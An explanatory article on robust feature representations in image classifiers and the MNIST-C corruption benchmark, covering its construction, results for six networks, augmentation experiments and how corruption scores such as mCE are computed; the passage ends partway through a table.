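# Robust feature representations in computer vision, and corruption benchmarks such as MNIST-C as measures of progress

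## What is a robust feature representation, and why is it a goal?

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that deals with extracting information from images. Its most studied task is classification, in which a program assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "7" or "school bus". The best programs for this are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and make few mistakes on test images that resemble those examples. Their accuracy can drop sharply when the images are noisy, blurred, foggy or shifted by a few pixels, changes that give people little trouble. Some researchers have responded by working on the internal quantities a network computes before it gives an answer. They reason that if these quantities depended on the content of the image and not on how it was taken, the answers would stay accurate. A robust feature representation is a set of internal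 quantities with that property, though researchers disagree about exactly what the property is.

### Encoder and readout

An image classifier has two parts, an encoder φ and a readout g. The encoder transforms the pixel values of an image x, layer by layer, into a vector φ(x), typically a few hundred or a few thousand numbers long. This vector is the image's representation, and its entries are features, which are quantities that the network computes from the image and uses in its prediction. The readout, which is the final layer or layers, turns the vector into a label, so the whole classifier is f(x) = g(φ(x)). The readout is usually linear. It computes a score w_k · φ(x) + b_k for each class k, where w_k is a list of weights and b_k is an offset, and predicts the class with the highest score.

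The encoder learns its features during training, which adjusts the encoder and the readout together until errors on the training images are rare. Any quantity that lowers the error can become a feature, such as the curvature of a pen stroke, the presence of fur or the colour of the sky.

Developers also reuse encoders. They train one on a very large image collection, then attach it to new readouts or other networks for tasks outside the original training. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) gives the example of LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures by passing the output of an image encoder, CLIP, to a language model. A weakness in the encoder carries over to whatever developers build on it, which is a practical reason to care about the representation as well as the accuracy of one classifier.

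This research often uses two datasets, MNIST and ImageNet. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and researchers use it mainly for quick prototyping. ImageNet is a collection of photographs from the web, and its standard version has 1,000 classes and more than a million training images.

### When the data change

Statisticians treat a dataset as a sample from a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), an image and its correct label. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution behind the training data and the one behind the data that the model meets later. Images from that other distribution are out-of-distribution. The probability of a pair factors into two terms:

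$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

In a covariate shift, the distribution of images p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not, so any given image would still get the same label. This happens when a traffic-sign classifier trained on daytime photographs is used at dusk. Gupta and Passerone contrast covariate shift with semantic shift, in which the new images belong to classes that were not in the training data. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot label those images correctly and can at best flag them. Work on robust features mostly concerns covariate shift.

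Shifts also differ in where they come from. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift synthetic if researchers make it by modifying existing images, and natural if it comes from unmodified images collected under other conditions. Corruptions and adversarial perturbations both produce synthetic shifts. A corruption is a change, such as noise, blur or fog, that leaves the correct label unchanged. Researchers choose it without reference to any model, so the same corruption can be used to test every model. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an algorithm computes to make one particular model err, often using that model's gradients.

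Deployed systems run into covariate shift routinely. Taori and colleagues cite, as a canonical example, the attempt to deploy a network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The study behind the example is by Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, who observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. (The remark that Taori and colleagues quote from it, that a laboratory accuracy assessment "goes only so far", is actually a journalist's, from the 2020 *MIT Technology Review* article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.)

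According to the magazine article, Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, and a patient could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read a scan. Google's network identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result in under ten minutes. But its designers had trained it on high-quality scans and made it reject any image below a quality threshold. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, adds that lighting varied from clinic to clinic, and that the system might conservatively call an image with blurs or dark areas "ungradable". The team eventually changed the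 protocol so that eye specialists reviewed such images before anyone referred the patient.

The designers expected trouble with poor images and had the system abstain on them, so the main problems were missing results and extra journeys rather than misdiagnoses. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites and measured 94.7% accuracy for vision-threatening disease, against 93.5% for the retina specialists who read the same images. The system caught 91.4% of the cases and the specialists 84.8%. Better features might have lowered the rejection rate, but only up to a point, since some blurs hide the anatomy that a diagnosis depends on and no encoder can recover it from the photograph.

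Abstaining is harder in a moving car. In March 2026, as Sriram and Shepardson reported for Reuters, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) escalated an investigation of Tesla's camera-based driver assistance that covers 3.2 million vehicles. The agency is concerned that the system did not detect glare, dust and other conditions that impaired its cameras. Its information request to Tesla describes the potential defect as a failure to detect reduced visibility and alert the driver with enough time to respond. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* lists nine reported incidents, one of them fatal. The investigation is now an engineering analysis, which the agency must conduct before it can seek a recall, but which is not a finding of fault.

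### Three meanings of "robust"

Mu and Gilmer (2019) offer *MNIST-C*, a set of MNIST digits altered in 15 ways, as a tool for designing systems that learn "robust feature representations that capture the underlying semantics of the input". They do not define semantics, but in practice an alteration counts as preserving it if a person would still give the image the same label. Many vision researchers would accept the quoted phrase as a goal, but people mean at least three different things by it.

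One property of a robust representation is invariance, which means the representation should barely change when the image is corrupted, so that φ(c(x)) ≈ φ(x) for a corruption c. Invariance is useful only if the features still tell the classes apart. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every image is perfectly invariant, but the readout would then give every digit the same label and be right 10% of the time on ten equally common digits.

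A representation can also be robust without being invariant. If raising an image's contrast doubles every feature, the representation changes a lot, but a linear readout with no offsets also doubles every class score, so the predicted class stays the same. Similarly, an encoder might record how far a digit slants. Shearing the image should change that feature, but a readout can learn to ignore it.

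It also matters what the representation is invariant to. Mu and Gilmer tested an MNIST network trained with adversarial perturbations. Pixel values in MNIST cluster near 0 (black) and 1 (white), and they cite earlier work showing that this type of network resists small perturbations by thresholding its input at around 0.5. If a perturbation adds 0.3 to a pixel of value 0.05, the result is 0.35, which is still below the threshold, so the input to the later layers doesn't change. But a corruption that brightens the whole image can push the background above the threshold and turn black into white. The adversarially trained network classified 44.64% of brightened digits correctly, compared with 97.32% for a network with ordinary training. Thresholding is probably the cause, though Mu and Gilmer did not run an experiment to isolate it.

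In a second sense, a representation is robust if its features keep predicting the label when the data change. Features usually fail to do this because they rely on cues that happen to accompany an object. For example, suppose a classifier has to separate equal numbers of boats and trains, and 95% of the boats in the training photographs have water in the background, as do 5% of the trains. A single feature that detects water in the lower half of the image then gives 95% accuracy. If new photographs come from a boatyard and a coastal railway, where 20% of the boats and 60% of the trains appear with water, the feature is right about only 20% of the boats and 40% of the trains. Accuracy falls to 30%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

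This is a covariate shift in the strict sense, since a boat on a trailer is still a boat and p(y | x) has not changed. But p(y | φ(x)), the probability of the label given the feature, has changed. In training, 95% of pictures with water showed a boat, and now only 25% do. The feature discards the hull, the wheels and everything else that would have kept the prediction right. It may still be very *invariant*, because water looks like water even under moderate blur or noise. This classifier could therefore score well on a test that only corrupts the original photographs.

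In the remaining sense, a robust representation uses the same cues that humans use. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, lean toward this meaning when they hope for networks that do not rely on "spurious correlations or cues inessential to the object's class". Human vision is an attractive standard because people cope with alterations they have never seen before, such as a new Instagram filter (Hendrycks and Dietterich's example).

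The features people use overlap a good deal with the features that stay predictive when conditions change, but some features belong to only one group. A texture too faint for people to see might predict the label under every condition anyone tries, and one theory of adversarial perturbations holds that networks rely heavily on patterns too subtle for people to notice. Conversely, people use colour to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, but they can't do this under an orange sodium street lamp, and a network that relied on the same cue would fail there too.

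### What the standard definitions measure

Any of these three properties would be a claim about φ. The definitions that researchers compute are claims about f. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption robustness of a classifier as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big]$$

The pair (x, y) is an image and its correct label, drawn from the ordinary data distribution 𝒟. The function c is one corruption, so c(x) is the corrupted image and f(c(x)) is the classifier's label for it. The probability ℙ that this label is correct is the classifier's accuracy under that corruption. The expectation 𝔼 averages this accuracy over C, the set of corruptions, weighting each corruption by a probability that is supposed to approximate how often it occurs in the world.

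The weight given to each corruption can change a classifier's score substantially. A classifier that is right on 90% of blurred images and 50% of foggy ones scores 70% if the two count equally and 86% if blur is weighted nine times as heavily because it is nine times as common. Nobody knows the true frequencies for a general-purpose benchmark, so its builders have to choose the weights.

For adversarial robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich give a common formulation:

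$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Here δ is a perturbation, an array of changes added to the pixels, and the norm ‖δ‖_p measures its size. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any one pixel value, and with p = 2, it is the Euclidean length of the array. The budget b is a small upper limit on this size, and the minimum is the value for the most damaging perturbation within that limit. Corruption robustness therefore measures average performance under changes that can be large, while adversarial robustness measures performance under the worst small change.

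As written, the adversarial formula uses one δ for the entire distribution, because the minimum is outside the probability. In most research, the attacker can choose a new δ for each image, and researchers measure the probability that f(x + δ) = y for *every* δ within the budget. The two values can differ a lot. If one perturbation fools the classifier on half of the images, another fools it on the other half, and no single perturbation fools it on more than half, the formula as written gives 50% and the per-image version gives zero.

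Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a measure of stability, the probability that f gives a slightly altered image the same label as the original, whether or not that label is correct. This measures the invariance of f's outputs, and it has the same flaw as before, because a classifier that labels every image "3" gets a perfect score. The corruption formula avoids this flaw by comparing each output with the correct label.

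None of these formulas measures the representation directly. If we write f(x) as g(φ(x)), the encoder φ affects the scores only through the labels that the readout g produces, so two networks that agree on every label get identical scores, however different their features are. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean the features are poor. For example, fog might shift the representations of all ten digits in the same direction, far enough for the old readout to mislabel them, while leaving the digits as separate from one another as before. Fitting a new readout would then recover the accuracy without changing the encoder.

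Researchers can examine a representation more directly. Gupta and Passerone passed 50 images from each of ten ImageNet classes through the encoder of the ImageBind model and used a simple classifier to separate the resulting vectors. The classifier was right on 100% of the clean images, but its accuracy fell to 74.8% when they added adversarial perturbations computed on a different network. They describe the perturbed classes as indistinguishable, which overstates the result, since guessing among the ten classes would give 10% accuracy.

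## How was MNIST-C built, and what did its authors find?

MNIST-C is a fixed set of corrupted digits for testing networks trained on clean ones. Norman Mu and Justin Gilmer, both then at Google, presented it at a machine learning workshop in 2019. Hendrycks and Dietterich had already built ImageNet-C, a suite of corrupted ImageNet photographs, and a similar suite for CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images. Mu and Gilmer wanted an equivalent for MNIST, which had no standard corrupted version.

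MNIST digits are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, which makes them quick to work with, but results on them may not carry over to larger images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), the early version of the ImageNet-C paper that Mu and Gilmer cite, warns that corruption tests on 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

### From 31 candidates to 15

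Mu and Gilmer started with 31 corruptions drawn from earlier work on robustness and image processing. For each, they picked one severity, high enough to lower neural networks' accuracy but low enough, in their judgement, to leave the digit legible. They then ran many training experiments to find corruptions that made convolutional networks fail in different ways. These networks slide small filters across an image to detect local patterns.

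They kept 15 corruptions based on four criteria. Each corruption had to be non-trivial, meaning that it lowered the accuracy of various models, and it had to preserve the digit's meaning. It also had to be realistic, meaning that it could plausibly occur without an attack on the model. The set as a whole had to be broad, so they dropped corruptions that looked alike or were hard for networks in the same way.

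The other 16 are available in a separate file, and include snow, frost, JPEG compression, reduced contrast and inversion of the whole image. Mu and Gilmer don't explain each omission, but later tests suggest reasons for a few. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) tested three networks on a mixture of chosen and rejected corruptions. JPEG compression was close to trivial, with error rates of 0.7% to 0.8%, against 0.6% to 0.7% on clean digits. Inverting the whole image gave error rates of 78% to 91%, but it overlaps with a corruption that Mu and Gilmer kept, which inverts a stripe of the image.

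One rejected candidate, pessimal noise, is random noise with optimized statistics. Mu and Gilmer chose those statistics to make one of their own networks make mistakes, then kept them fixed, so pessimal noise is hardly a corruption in the sense used so far.

Even the 15 corruptions that Mu and Gilmer kept depend partly on the models. The program that adds fog to a digit doesn't use a network, but they set the severities to expose "blind spots of modern convolutional networks" and used those networks' performance to decide which corruptions were redundant. The resulting suite will tend to be hard for networks like the ones they had, and it may miss weaknesses peculiar to other designs.

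Mu and Gilmer released the corrupted images in June 2019 so that everyone could test on the same pixels, and they also released the code that generates them. The test set has 150,000 corrupted images, with 10,000 digits under each of 15 corruptions. *RECAP* (2026) uses the name "MNIST-C" for a different set, made by applying ImageNet-C's corruptions to MNIST at five severities each, so scores on the two sets are not comparable.

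### What the corruptions do to a digit

Mu and Gilmer adapted seven of their corruptions from ImageNet-C, including two kinds of noise. Shot noise imitates the graininess caused by light reaching a camera sensor in discrete particles. Impulse noise scatters black and white pixels over the light digit and its black background, as errors in stored data can.

Two more of the seven are blurs. Glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels, so the digit looks as if it were behind frosted glass, and motion blur smears it along a random line. Brightness lightens the whole image. Fog covers the digit with a cloudy texture made by the diamond-square algorithm, which is also used to generate random landscapes. Spatter hides small regions under random splotches, like mud or rain on a lens. Hendrycks and Dietterich had offered spatter as one of four extra corruptions for use during development, separate from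 ImageNet-C's 15 main ones.

Four of MNIST-C's corruptions change the digit's geometry: shear slants it, scale resizes it, rotate turns it and translate shifts it. None of ImageNet-C's main corruptions shifts, turns or slants the whole picture.

The last four add marks to the digit or redraw it. Stripe inverts the pixel values in a vertical band down the centre, so the digit there is dark on a light background. Dotted line and zigzag each lay a randomly oriented line over the image. Canny edges replaces the image with the output of the Canny edge detector, a standard program that marks where brightness changes abruptly. This turns each pen stroke into an outline.

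Mu and Gilmer attribute every corruption to a possible real-world cause. They attribute both kinds of noise, motion blur and the four geometric changes to the camera setup; brightness, stripe, fog and glass blur to the surroundings; and spatter, the added lines and Canny edges to physical modification of the digit. Most of these explanations are plausible, but those for stripe and Canny edges are the weakest. It is hard to think of lighting that would swap black and white inside a neat vertical band, and edge maps are normally made by software. Both corruptions have a large effect on the results.

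### Can people still read them?

Mu and Gilmer checked by eye that the corruptions preserve the images' meaning. They also printed random samples of the digits that a network got wrong, and found that a majority of its errors were on images a person would easily classify correctly. The remaining errors, whose share is unknown, were on images that a person might not easily classify correctly.

They did not measure human accuracy on MNIST-C, so they have no figure to support their statement that networks remain "far below the human level performance". For the general claim that people cope better than networks with altered images, they cite Dodge and Karam (2017). *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* found that people did much better than networks under distortions such as blur and noise, but it did not test them on MNIST-C digits. Qin and colleagues later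 wrote that the corruptions "do not seem to affect human performance", also without measuring it.

Mu and Gilmer's training results provide some indirect evidence about human accuracy. When they trained a network on a single corruption and tested it on new digits with the same corruption, it was right at least 98.58% of the time for each of the 15 corruptions. So the corrupted images still contain almost all of the information needed to identify the digit. People may not be able to use that information, though, since a network might rely on traces too faint to see. Human accuracy is probably high, but these data aren't enough to tell whether it is 95% or 99% on glass-blurred digits.

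### Six networks on the corrupted digits

Mu and Gilmer compared six networks that had not been trained on the corruptions. Their baseline was a simple convolutional network trained on clean digits. The other five came from research on defending networks against adversarial perturbations.

Three of these five are convolutional networks trained adversarially, that is, on perturbed copies of the training images. Two of them used perturbations from projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image's pixels in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error, and keeps the total change to any pixel within a fixed limit. Madry and colleagues developed the first of these two, labelled PGD-A in the table below.

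The second, PGD-B, comes from *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (Wang and Yu, 2019). Wang and Yu used ten PGD steps per image and let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also trained a network of the same design on perturbations from a generator, a second neural network that learns to fool the classifier while the classifier learns to resist them.

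The capsule network comes from *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018). Its units are grouped into capsules, and each capsule outputs a vector that encodes whether a pattern is present and attributes of the pattern, such as its pose. An attached network reconstructs the digit from the vector for the predicted class. If the reconstruction differs too much from the input, the system flags the input as suspicious.

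Schott, Rauber and colleagues introduced ABS ("analysis by synthesis") in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018). It contains ten generative models, each of which has learned what images of one digit look like. To classify an image, ABS searches each model for the settings that best reproduce the image, then chooses the digit whose model fits it best.

The table shows the percentage of test digits each network classified correctly, for clean digits and eight of the 15 corruptions. The averages cover all 15.

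| Test digits | Plain | Capsule | ABS | PGD-A | PGD-B | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.22 | 99.39 | 98.99 | 98.40 | 98.45 | 98.93 |
| Shot noise | 98.26 | 98.27 | 97.34 | 98.05 | 98.16 | 98.38 |
| Impulse noise | 95.20 | 85.45 | 97.10 | 57.47 | 55.72 | 50.26 |
| Brightness | 97.32 | 19.67 | 98.08 | 44.64 | 10.36 | 31.03 |
| Fog | 91.68 | 16.31 | 52.14 | 65.21 | 50.08 | 62.31 |
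| Stripe | 91.47 | 30.30 | 24.39 | 62.54 | 80.20 | 76.31 |
| Zigzag | 91.79 | 83.83 | 96.19 | 70.09 | 76.00 | 82.07 |
| Translate | 56.33 | 63.73 | 50.24 | 53.75 | 60.36 | 58.88 |
| Canny edges | 67.17 | 78.47 | 62.81 | 79.76 | 80.54 | 82.62 |
| Average | 91.21 | 77.60 | 82.46 | 80.06 | 78.86 | 81.14 |

Mu and Gilmer's averages include the clean digits as a sixteenth condition, which raises them slightly. Without the clean digits, the plain network's average accuracy is 90.68%. With them included, its average error rate is 8.79%, about 11 times its error rate of 0.78% on clean digits alone.

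Most of the plain network's errors come from two corruptions. Its accuracy falls to 56.33% on translated digits and 67.17% on Canny edges, but stays above 91% on each of the other 13. Translation probably hurts because MNIST digits are always centred, so the later layers of a network can come to rely on where each stroke is, even though convolutional filters respond to a stroke anywhere in the image. All six networks do badly on translation, with accuracies within 14 points of each other, so it lowers every average but does little to distinguish the networks.

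The plain network has the best average even though it ranks first on only four corruptions: motion blur, rotation, stripe and fog. The other networks have lower averages because they each fail severely on a few corruptions. PGD-B classifies 10.36% of brightened digits correctly, about the same as random guessing. ABS is better than the plain network on brightness, impulse noise and zigzag but gets fewer than a quarter of the striped digits right.

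The capsule network, an extreme case, comes last, 13.6 points behind the plain network. Nearly all of that gap is due to brightness, fog and stripe, which all lighten some or all of the black background. Over the other 12 corruptions, the capsule network averages 89.7% and the plain network 90.0%. If Mu and Gilmer had counted brightness, fog and stripe as one kind of failure and kept only one of them, the capsule network would have had a much better average. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement about what makes a set of corruptions broad.

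Mu and Gilmer's main finding was that the three adversarially trained networks make 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors as the plain one. This was surprising because earlier work had found that adversarial training improved accuracy on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. The way these networks threshold their input probably accounts for some of the extra errors on MNIST. However, all three beat the plain network on Canny edges by at least 12 points.

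The comparison also depends on which plain network serves as the baseline. Qin and colleagues tested two other convolutional networks, trained without adversarial perturbations but with an added network for redrawing the digit. These misclassified about 66% of foggy digits, compared with 8% for Mu and Gilmer's baseline. Different images probably didn't cause the gap, because Qin and colleagues' error rates for a capsule network match Mu and Gilmer's to within rounding on six of the seven corruptions that both papers cover, including fog.

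If Mu and Gilmer's baseline had scored only 34% on fog, it would still have averaged about 87.6% and ranked first. But another plain network might also do worse on other corruptions, and Qin and colleagues did not report results for brightness or stripe. Scores can also vary widely with the training method. In *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020) trained one network in several ways and got accuracies from about 33% to 96% on stripe and from about 65% to 99% on fog. One baseline is therefore not enough to show that plain convolutional networks are more robust than defended ones. A safer conclusion is that a defence against small adversarial perturbations can leave a network unable to handle some ordinary changes.

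Accuracy alone is also a somewhat unfair measure of the capsule network, because Frosst and colleagues built it to flag suspicious images. Qin and colleagues set the threshold so that the system flags 5% of clean digits by mistake. Their capsule network misclassified 83.7% of foggy digits, but 0.0% were both misclassified and unflagged. The check was less useful on rotated digits, where the network misclassified 6.5% of images and failed to flag about a third of those errors (2.2% of images). Whether a wrong answer with a warning counts as a failure depends on the use, as it did with the ungradable retinal scans in Thailand, but MNIST-C accuracy counts it as one.

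### Training on the corruptions

Mu and Gilmer tested how much adding corrupted digits to the training data would help a network that does badly on them. They trained the plain network on clean MNIST until it stopped improving, then continued training it on corrupted digits in three ways.

In the "single" condition, they trained the network on one corruption and tested it on that same corruption. In the "all" condition, they trained it on all 31 candidates together. In the "all but one" condition, they trained it on 30 candidates and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each of the 15 corruptions in the benchmark. Only this last condition tests how well the network handles a corruption it wasn't trained on. Some of the results, again in percent correct, are as follows.

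| Test digits | Clean training only | All but one | All | Single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.22 | 99.06 | 99.06 | 99.38 |
| Translate | 56.33 | 87.39 | 96.88 | 99.07 |
| Canny edges | 67.17 | 73.98 | 95.72 | 99.11 |
| Fog | 91.68 | 96.57 | 96.38 | 99.29 |
| Zigzag | 91.79 | 96.13 | 97.92 | 99.05 |
| Brightness | 97.32 | 94.99 | 97.75 | 99.33 |
| Scale | 96.01 | 85.40 | 97.54 | 99.39 |
| Stripe | 91.47 | 75.36 | 98.21 | 99.28 |
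| Average | 91.21 | 92.58 | 97.60 | 99.15 |

Training on the test corruption nearly solves the problem, with an average of 99.15%. Even Canny edges goes from 67.17% to 99.11%. Training on all 31 corruptions at once is almost as effective, at 97.60%, and costs only 0.16 points on clean digits. When the test corruption is missing from the training data, though, the average is 92.58%, just 1.37 points better than with no corrupted training data at all. (Mu and Gilmer's text has slightly different averages, 90.4% rising to 91.7%, and 98.0% for training on everything. They don't explain the difference, but those figures may cover all 31 corruptions.)

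The small average gain combines large changes in both directions. Translation improves by 31 points, which alone adds 1.94 points to the average, more than the whole net gain. Stripe loses 16 points and scale loses 11. Of the 14 corruptions other than translation, eight improve and six get worse, and their average falls from 93.13% to 92.49%. Mu and Gilmer describe the overall improvement as minimal, and based on these figures, performance on a typical unseen corruption may not have improved at all.

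Some of the gains make sense because the training data included similar corruptions. When zigzag was left out, the network still trained on dotted lines and solid lines, and its error rate on zigzags fell by about half, from 8.2% to 3.9%. When fog was left out, it still trained on frost, snow, brightness and reduced contrast, and its error rate on fog fell from 8.3% to 3.4%. When translation was left out, it still trained on rotation, scaling, shearing and an elastic distortion that moves small patches of the image. This suggests that learning transfers between similar corruptions, though Mu and Gilmer did not vary the training set systematically enough to establish it.

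Similarity to the training corruptions can't fully explain the results. The network trained on digits with every pixel inverted, yet it did worse on stripe, which inverts only part of the image. One guess is that it learned to decide whether an entire image was inverted and read it accordingly, which would go wrong on a partly inverted image. The decline on scale is harder to explain, because the other geometric changes were all in the training data. Mu and Gilmer do not discuss either decline.

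They also report one figure for each condition and don't indicate how much it would change if they retrained the network. That variation can be large. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) reports an average accuracy of 30.1% on MNIST-C's foggy digits, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. A fall of 0.6 points across 14 corruptions could easily be noise, so the experiment is better evidence that the benefit was small than that there was any harm.

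The first of Mu and Gilmer's two conclusions is that a benchmark for out-of-distribution robustness "loses its meaning" when a model trains directly on its corruptions, because the score then greatly overstates how well the model would handle new ones. In their experiments, training on all 31 corruptions gave an average error rate of 2.40%, but the same method had an error rate of 7.42%, about three times as high, when the test corruption was left out of training.

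The second conclusion is that data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) can be useful but does not solve the problem of generalizing to unfamiliar data. The experiment supports this only for the one simple kind of augmentation they tested on the benchmark, in which the network trains on a mixture of ready-made corruptions.

Hendrycks and Dietterich had taken a similar position on ImageNet-C. They discouraged training on its corruptions, asked researchers who did so to say so clearly, and allowed training on other distortions. They intended their four extra corruptions for tuning models without using the test set. Mu and Gilmer's 16 rejected corruptions could serve the same purpose for MNIST-C, but some closely resemble the test corruptions. For example, the solid line is so similar to the zigzag that the zigzag would not be wholly new to a network tuned on the solid line.

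Researchers can ignore the rule, since TensorFlow's *mnist_corrupted*, a widely available copy of the dataset, includes 60,000 corrupted training images for each corruption alongside the 10,000 test images. Readers therefore have to check what a network trained on before comparing a high MNIST-C score with the 91.21% of Mu and Gilmer's baseline.

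## How is a corruption score computed, and what can it hide?

Testing a network on a corruption suite gives one accuracy for each corruption, or five if the suite has five severities. Researchers usually combine these into a single number using one of several formulas. Each formula gives some mistakes more weight than others, so the choice of formula can change which network ranks worst, as it does in MNIST-C's published results.

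### Mean accuracy

The simplest score is mean accuracy, the average of a network's accuracies over the corruptions in the suite. A network that correctly classifies 98% of noisy digits, 94% of blurred digits and 60% of shifted digits has a mean accuracy of 84%. If each corruption has the same number of test images, mean accuracy is also the share of all corrupted images that the network classifies correctly.

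The averages that Mu and Gilmer published, such as the plain network's 91.21%, include the clean digits. Leaving these out lowers the six networks' averages by 0.5 to 1.5 points and doesn't change their order. But a new network averaged over only the 15 corruptions will look a little worse than it is when compared with the published figures.

Mean accuracy doesn't account for how hard each corruption is. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that fog often obscures an object's class more than brightness does, and they wanted to put the corruptions on a common scale before averaging them.

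### Mean corruption error

For ImageNet-C, they did this by dividing a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The corruption error (CE) of a network f on corruption c is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{E_{1,c}^{f}+E_{2,c}^{f}+\dots+E_{5,c}^{f}}{E_{1,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}+E_{2,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}+\dots+E_{5,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

where each E is an error rate and its first subscript is the severity, from 1 to 5. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

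For example, ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, misclassifies about 32% of brightened images, averaged over the five severities. AlexNet misclassifies 56.5%, so ResNet-50's CE for brightness is 57%. Under fog, ResNet-50's error rate is about 54% and AlexNet's is 81.9%, which gives a CE of 66%. ResNet-50's average CE over all 15 corruptions is 76.7%.

Dividing by a baseline makes errors count for more on corruptions where the baseline makes few of them. Suppose a baseline misclassifies 2% of images under one corruption and 40% under another, while a new network misclassifies 6% and 20%. The new network's mean error is 13%, compared with 21% for the baseline. But the two ratios are 3 and 0.5, so its mCE is 175%. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) gives the usual interpretation, that a model with an mCE above one (100%) is less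 robust than the baseline. Under that interpretation, the new network in this example is less robust than the baseline, even though its mean error is lower.

The ranking of networks by mCE can depend on the choice of baseline, although any baseline gives a usable scale. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one with an error rate of 100%, which would turn mCE into ordinary mean error. The choice has a modest effect on ImageNet-C, where AlexNet's error rates run from 56.5% to 92.3%, so an error on the most heavily weighted corruption counts 1.6 times as much as one on the least heavily weighted. On MNIST-C, the plain network's error rates run from 1.74% on shot noise to 43.67% on translation, so the factor is 25.

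The main argument for mCE is continuity with earlier work. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) calls it the established metric for ImageNet-C, and AlexNet's errors are public, so readers can compare scores from different papers and convert a CE back into an error rate. But *Noisy Learning for Neural ODEs Acts as a Robustness Locus Widening* (2022) does not divide by AlexNet's errors, partly because it studies networks with adaptive depth and AlexNet's depth is fixed.

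### Relative mCE

A network can have a low mCE because it makes few errors on any images, corrupted or not. To measure only the damage done by corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the error rate on clean images from both halves of the fraction:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

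(The inner brackets are missing from the printed formula, but the published scores match this version.) Relative mCE is the average relative CE over all the corruptions. Brightness raises ResNet-50's error rate by about 8 points, from 23.9%, and AlexNet's by 13 points, from 43.5%, for a relative CE of 62%. JPEG compression raises ResNet-50's error rate by about 23 points and AlexNet's by about 17, for a relative CE of 132%. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on all 15 corruptions, yet its relative mCE is 105.0%, because its error rate rises slightly more than AlexNet's on average.

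Relative mCE is useful for measuring how much worse a network performs on corrupted images than on clean ones, but it is a poor guide to which network to use. A program that guesses at random does equally badly on both, so its relative mCE is zero, and a network can beat that score only by doing better on corrupted images than on clean ones.

The subtraction also makes the denominators smaller and more uneven. SqueezeNet, a compact network about as accurate as AlexNet on clean images, has a relative mCE of 117.9%. Nearly half of the excess over 100% comes from JPEG compression, where the network's relative CE is 229%.

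### MNIST-C's scores recalculated

Mu and Gilmer use their plain network as the baseline, and MNIST-C has only one severity, so each relative CE is a network's rise in error on a corruption divided by the plain network's rise. They report a relative mCE of 449% for PGD-A, the first of their adversarially trained networks. Its accuracy falls from 98.40% on clean digits to 44.64% on brightened ones, a drop of 53.76 points. The plain network's accuracy drops by only 1.90 points, so the ratio for brightness is about 28. The ratios for all 15 corruptions add up to about 67, so brightness alone accounts for 42% of the score. Without it, PGD-A's relative mCE would be 279%.

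PGD-A does fail on brightness, but the formula gives this failure too much weight compared with others. On stripe, PGD-A loses 35.86 points and the plain network loses 7.75, a ratio of 4.6. PGD-A's loss on brightness is 1.5 times its loss on stripe but counts six times as much in the score.

A score with such a small denominator is also sensitive to chance. If the plain network had classified another 95 of the 10,000 brightened digits correctly, PGD-A's relative mCE would have risen from 449% to 638% without any change in PGD-A.

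The table gives several scores, as percentages, for all six networks, recalculated from the published accuracies. The means cover the 15 corruptions and exclude the clean digits.

| Network | Mean accuracy | mCE | Relative mCE | Relative mCE without brightness | Lowest accuracy on any corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.68 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 56.33 (translate) |
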